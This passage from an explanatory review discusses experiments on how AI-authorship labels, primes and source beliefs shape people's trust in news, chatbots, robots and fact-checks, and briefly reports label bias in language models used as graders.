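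This method could separate belief from accessibility if researchers measured both in advance. Accessibility should moderate the step from seeing the machine agent to thinking of the rule (*p* in the formula), and perceived reliability should moderate the step from thinking of the rule to trusting the agent (*r*). If high scorers on the belief scale think of the rule no more often than low scorers but rely on it more when they do, the scale measures perceived reliability rather than accessibility.

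The measure of the middle step is the weak point, because researchers assign the cue at random but only observe whether people thought of the rule. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this than a belief scale does, because it measures how far an interface triggered the positive machine heuristic. In its preregistered experiment with 291 people, this measure predicted trust in a fact-checker. But people who already trust a fact-checker for some other reason may be more likely to think, or say, that it is objective. Asking before the judgement would avoid this problem, but the question might itself bring the rule to mind.

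Priming experiments deal with this problem by changing accessibility for randomly chosen participants, though large replications suggest that the effect of priming may be tiny. These experiments need a separate measure of trust, which a belief scale could provide.

The communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee is wary of moderated mediation when researchers have no good reason to expect the relationships they test. Lee also raises a more basic objection to the machine heuristic, first in a 2024 article and then in *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), an interview about it. The older "computers are social actors" theory holds that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people, because they respond without thinking. The machine heuristic implies that people respond to machines differently. If people rely on heuristics most when they think least, inattention should increase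 the difference between responses to humans and machines according to the machine heuristic, but remove it according to the older theory.

The theories conflict less than they first appear to, because they can describe different responses. A person may thank a chatbot out of habit and still think it has no political bias. Lee reconciles them by proposing that people apply the machine heuristic only when they are paying attention to the source, which happens when something fails to meet their expectations. On this account, the resident could firmly believe the rule and have had it in mind all afternoon, but still not use it if the automated report reads like any other letter from the water board.

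This might explain why the label had no overall effect in Jung and colleagues' experiment, since a short tweet from a news bot may contain nothing surprising. Participants recognised the label when asked, but they may not have considered it while judging the tweet. Lee says that the model still needs testing. An experimenter could have the travel agent make an odd remark halfway through the booking for only some customers. If Lee is right, strong believers should favour the machine mainly after the odd remark, even though they believed in the rule just as strongly before it.

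## Experiments on primes and labels for machine sources

Researchers have used both primes and labels to study how people judge machines. A prime comes before the case being judged, whereas a label is part of the case. If the message about the town's pipes ends with "written by AI", the resident learns something about the message from the label, whether or not she was primed earlier.

A label can both supply the cue for a rule and bring the rule to mind. Suppose the resident trusts the message less because of the label. She may have been thinking "machines lack judgement" all afternoon, and only needed to find out that a machine was involved. Or the label may have reminded her of a rule she hadn't thought about for months. Comparing labelled with unlabelled messages can't separate these explanations. To study accessibility, an experimenter has to show everyone the same label and vary what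 they did beforehand.

Researchers in this field also use "priming" to mean telling people something about the case in advance, for example that a chatbot cares about them. Such a statement can change a judgement simply because people believe it, so it works more like an early label than like a crossword containing words about professors.

### Telling readers who wrote a story

*The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 820 Americans read a short news story about the weather or the stock market. The byline was either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half the participants first had to spend five seconds on instructions that told them whether a human or an algorithm had written the story.

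Waddell calls these instructions source priming. About 98% of people who received them could say afterwards who had written the story, compared with no more than 53% of those who didn't.

Readers who saw the instructions found the story more credible when it came from a human than from an algorithm. For readers who didn't see them, the author made no difference (p = .94). After the instructions, trustworthiness ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 5.10 for the human and 4.57 for the algorithm. Waddell's overall averages imply about 4.82 and 4.81 without the instructions.

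The simplest explanation is that people can't respond to a byline they haven't noticed. If that were the whole explanation, the half who could recall the author without instructions should have produced about half of the gap, or 0.28 points. The actual gap without instructions was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.28 points either way, so chance could just about explain the shortfall. The instructions may also have made people think the researcher cared about authorship.

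The experiment doesn't show that any rule became more accessible. The instructions named the author of the story people were about to read, which made the cue harder to miss. Waddell also asked people how far they agreed that news written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. Agreement averaged only 2.9 out of 7 and did not explain the effect of authorship on credibility. That rule would have favoured the algorithm, but readers who knew who wrote the story preferred the human.

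An experimenter could turn the instructions into a real prime by using them to announce the author of a different story, then showing everyone the second story with its actual byline in large type. If the announcement still changed how much the byline affected participants' judgements, it couldn't be because it had revealed who wrote the second story.

### A chatbot's motives and a robot's morals

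Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Regardless of what they were told, half of each group talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

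In the first group, 88% of people believed the chatbot cared, and they rated its advice higher. In the second group, 79% believed it was neutral, but in the third only 44% believed it was malicious.

These statements gave people a belief about the particular chatbot in front of them. Someone who always assumes that a caring adviser gives good advice would rate the chatbot more highly after learning that it cares, even if that rule came to mind no more easily than before. The low figure for the third group, more than half of whom rejected the statement, also suggests that people were weighing a claim, which they don't have to do with a word in a crossword.

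The ratings may also have been partly accurate. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive, so the groups rated somewhat different conversations. This might be why the statements had more effect with GPT-3, whose replies could adapt more to what people wrote. Asking people to rate a recording of somebody else's conversation would remove this difference.

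Three studies by Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, came closer to using a real prime. (HRI is human–robot interaction, and "zero-history" means people are meeting the robot for the first time.) The proposed heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness together instead of separately. Banks set three criteria for it: the judgements must rise and fall together, a prime must be able to make them more accessible, and they must influence some further judgement.

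In the first study, 422 people watched a video of a humanoid robot called Ray. They rated whether it had a mind, was capable of morality, could experience pain and was trustworthy. All four ratings were positively correlated, with correlations from .17 to .51, which met the first criterion.

In the second study, 400 other people looked at a magazine cover in what seemed to be an unrelated task. Some saw a science magazine with headlines about good and decent robots, and others saw a fashion magazine. They then watched either the robot or a woman give the name Ray in an introduction. The science cover raised the robot's average rating from 2.83 to 2.99 out of 7, and lowered the woman's from 5.68 to 5.33. The more highly people rated Ray, the less distance they wanted to keep.

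The cover narrowed the gap between the robot and the woman by about half a point (p = .032), but roughly two-thirds of this came from lower ratings of the woman. This would fit better if the decent robots had become a standard of comparison that made her look less impressive than if the cover had strengthened a rule about robots. Banks had also expected the four ratings to be more closely related for a robot than for a person, but found them slightly less so.

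The third study repeated the second with 42 students who met Ray in person. The students' four ratings of the robot no longer correlated significantly with one another, and the magazine cover made almost no difference (averages of 3.50 with the prime and 3.49 without). Banks abandoned the planned analysis. The students may have differed from the online participants, the cover was now a black-and-white printout, and the robot's air-driven muscles hissed, any of which could have affected the results. But a study with 42 people needs a difference of about a full point to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this one was very unlikely to detect a shift of 0.16.

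Even if the experiment had clearly succeeded, it would not have shown that the prime changed a rule. A headline about decent robots could raise all four ratings by changing how people see Ray, much as a trait word can change how they see Donald. A primed rule should instead make one judgement depend more on another. Suppose half of the participants learned that Ray could recognise human feelings. If the prime made the inference from having a mind to being trustworthy more accessible, this information should increase trust more after the science cover than after the fashion cover.

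### How labels affect judgements

Most of the recent experiments use labels. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, showed Dutch participants a headline about a donation to a museum or a rise in immigration, and credited it to a journalist or to AI. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people rated answers to health questions while a device tracked their eyes. In another experiment, 433 people in China rated eight popular science posts, half of them false. Some posts carried a red warning that AI had generated them.

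| What people judged | People | AI label compared with | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (Morosoli and colleagues) | 207 | Human label | Source less credible (*d* about 0.4) |
| Weather and market news (Waddell) | 820 | Human byline | Credibility 0.20 lower out of 7 |
| Health answers (Sun and colleagues) | 40 | Human label | Trust 0.13 lower out of 5 |
| Comments with fallacies (Nahar and colleagues) | 505 | Human label | Logic rating 0.82 lower out of 5 |
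| The same comments | 505 | No label | Little difference |
| True science posts in China | 433 | No label | Credibility 0.21 lower out of 5 |
| False science posts in China | 433 | No label | Credibility higher |

People rated the logic of comments with fallacies at 3.35 on average when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named AI, and 2.40 when there was no label. The AI label therefore changed the ratings very little, while the human label made people more lenient. Without the unlabelled group, we might have concluded that the AI label made people more critical. Morosoli, Sun and Waddell and their colleagues had no such group, so their results could reflect trust in people as much as distrust of machines.

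The human label may have worked by making people stop reading sooner. Participants who saw comments credited to a human, or to a human with AI assistance, spent about 25 minutes on the task, compared with 28 for the others, a difference of roughly six seconds per comment. In the eye-tracking study, people looked more often at the label when it was "human" and more often at the answer when the label was "AI".

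This fits the sufficiency principle, since people who stop at the author's name are more likely to miss a fallacy. Stopping there would also explain why sound comments, which had no mistakes to miss, got similar ratings under every label. If so, the label affected how carefully people read as well as which rule they used. The size of the effect calls for some caution, because the researchers drew attention to the label at the start and then showed each person the same label on all 32 comments.

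The Dutch result has a different weakness. Among people who saw the AI label, only 44% later said a human hadn't written the article, and 26% said a human had. So either the label influenced people who couldn't remember it, or a minority reacted strongly. Neither explanation fits easily with Waddell's experiment, where a byline that half the readers couldn't recall had no effect.

Measurements taken while people look at something could show whether a label changes what they see or only what they report. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Both AI and human labels increased an early response linked to detecting a mismatch, and wrong labels increased a later response linked to re-evaluation. The labels therefore affected people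 before they gave any answer, but the early response isn't a sign of a rule specific to AI, since both labels produced it.

The timing of the label also matters. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, found that naming AI in the byline had no significant effect on credibility, but revealing its use later reduced credibility. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people and found that an early label made the message less credible and that people retained 17% less of the information. This result fits poorly with the idea that an AI label generally makes people read more carefully.

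A label given after reading, like a prime given then, could help to separate the effects of people's judgement rules from the effects of how they read. But it also reveals that somebody concealed the use of AI, and people may be reacting to that. Telling everyone at the start that they would learn the author's identity at the end would largely solve this.

### Whether two opposing rules explain the mixed results

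One possible reason for the mixed results is that a label brings the positive machine heuristic to mind in one study and the negative one in another.

The best numbers on this come from Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*. They showed 506 people in Beijing a conspiracy theory about either a plane crash or the drug company Pfizer. Labels named an AI or a human as the author, and an AI or a human as the fact-checker. On five-point scales, naming an AI author raised the positive heuristic by 0.54 points and the negative one by 1.03. Each point on the positive scale went with 0.33 points more credibility, and each point on the negative scale with 0.20 points less:

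$$0.54 \times 0.33 \approx 0.18 \qquad 1.03 \times (-0.20) \approx -0.21$$

The two effects almost cancelled out, and the label had no significant overall effect on credibility. This is what we would expect if the label had brought two opposing rules to mind.

The scales are a problem, however. People rated whether "the author of the news you just read" was mechanistic, for example, or had machine-like precision. Most people would call an AI more mechanistic than a journalist even if they never used that fact to judge a story. The ratings describe one author, whereas a rule is a general belief about what follows from being a machine. People also gave their ratings after reading, so those who found the story convincing may have called its author precise for that reason.

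Two other experiments on fact-checking are also hard to interpret. Liao and colleagues found that the negative heuristic, like the positive one, predicted trust in a fact-checker. People were more likely to apply the negative heuristic when the system checked posts against evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news. This makes some sense, because weighing evidence seems like a job for a person.

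Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, had 480 people judge corrections from a human, an AI or both together. Both the AI and the combined team evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human alone, but people judged the AI's corrections to be lower in quality and the team's to be higher.

Because the two rules have opposite effects, the theory is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change. Each rule has its own chance of coming to mind and its own effect when it does, so there are four unknown quantities, but most experiments report only one overall difference. To explain the results rather than redescribe them, the theory must predict which rule will have the larger overall effect.

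The accessibility account suggests that an AI label should do more damage on a contested political topic than on a simple report, because "machines lack human judgement" should come to mind more readily. Waddell tested this by adding political claims to some of the stories, such as crediting President Biden's policies for a rise in the stock market. The effect of the author didn't change significantly (p = .88). Morosoli and colleagues found that the label reduced credibility about equally for the museum and immigration topics.

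The Dutch label did make people less willing to share the immigration story, but not the museum story. This may be because people worry more about their reputation when they share political stories, which would explain the result without any rule of thumb about machines. Both experiments, especially the Dutch one, could have missed a modest difference between topics. Still, the prediction has failed in its most direct tests.

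The Chinese experiment looks like the strongest case for two rules, because the same label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. The proposed explanation is that the label suggested objectivity, which helped the false posts, and also coldness and a lack of expertise, which hurt the true ones. But the positive rule could help mainly the false posts only if readers already responded differently to true and false posts, and the explanation leaves out what would bring a different rule to mind in each case.

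A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own opinion, so they rated posts closer to the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in a pretest rated above 3.5 out of 5, and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose a true post would normally get a 4 and a false one a 2, and the label moves both ratings a tenth of the way towards the middle, to 3.9 and 2.1. The label would then lower the true post's credibility and raise the false one's, even if people applied no rule about machines.

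A general dislike of AI could add to this. People with more negative attitudes towards AI lowered their ratings of labelled true posts more and, for one of the two topics, raised their ratings of labelled false posts less. To test the explanation, researchers could include false posts that most people find convincing. The label should make these posts less credible if it mainly makes people unsure, but more credible if it makes false posts seem more objective.

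None of the label experiments tested accessibility directly. Such a test would adapt the design that isolates the choice of rule. One group could practise on disputes in which they accept a measuring instrument's answer over an eyewitness's, and another on disputes in which they prefer a local person's judgement to a formula's. Everyone would then read the same message with the same AI label. If the label helped the message in the first group and hurt it in the second, the practice must have changed how people used the label.

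### Labels on real platforms

All of these results come from surveys and laboratories. There seem to be no published field data on which rule platform users apply when they see an AI label, or on whether recent experience changes it. This is a serious gap, because people in an experiment usually know they will have to give an opinion, while someone scrolling through a feed may never look at the label.

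Feeds also mix labelled and unlabelled posts, and this can change what a label means. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others that presented the same Airbnb profiles as written by AI or by people. The AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. They also describe research in which warnings on some posts made the posts without warnings more credible.

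A platform could measure how labels affect behaviour by showing them to a random subset of users and comparing how often each group opens, shares or reports the same posts. To test the role of accessibility, it would also have to vary what people saw earlier, for instance by showing some of them several stories about AI errors before the labelled post.

### Language models as judges

Labels also affect language models that researchers use to grade text. Sun and colleagues gave eight models the same health answers, and every model gave higher trust ratings when the label named a human author, although a few differences weren't statistically significant. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale found that even an author's nationality could bias models' evaluations, according to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*. But labels made almost no difference when Nahar and colleagues had three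 models judge fallacies, so the effect depends on the task, the model or both.

These experiments aren't yet evidence of accessibility in the human sense, which concerns how earlier use affects an idea in memory, because they changed the label inside the prompt, not what came before it. A model may score human-labelled text higher because its training data contain the same preference. Sun and colleagues found that the models gave the label more "attention" per word than the answer, but attention here is a numerical weight in a calculation. A meaningless placeholder label received the most weight, so the weight doesn't measure trust. A closer parallel would put practice disputes in the prompt before the case, then test whether their influence faded as more unrelated text separated them from the case. Even then, the disputes would be in the model's input, whereas a person has to retrieve them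 from memory.

### When trusting the machine is a good rule

Whether "trust the machine" is a good rule depends on the task. The comments with fallacies are a current example, because people and models judged the same comments. The table shows their average ratings for logic, out of 5. A larger gap means the judge told sound comments from flawed ones more clearly. People's ratings of sound comments hardly varied with the label, so both of their rows use the overall average.

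| Judge | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
| People who saw a human label | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |

On this measure, people who saw no label did better than all three models, and people who saw a human label did worse than all three. This comparison is rough because people and models may use the scale differently. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, while the models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature or tradition. Someone who always trusted the models would therefore catch some mistakes that people miss and accept others that people would notice.

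The right answer also changes as systems improve. Newer models have already replaced the three in the table. The early experiment behind the machine heuristic was about news selection, which, as Waddell points out, is quite different from news writing. People who learned to trust machines from calculators may trust a chatbot too much, and people who gave up on an early chatbot may now distrust a much better one.
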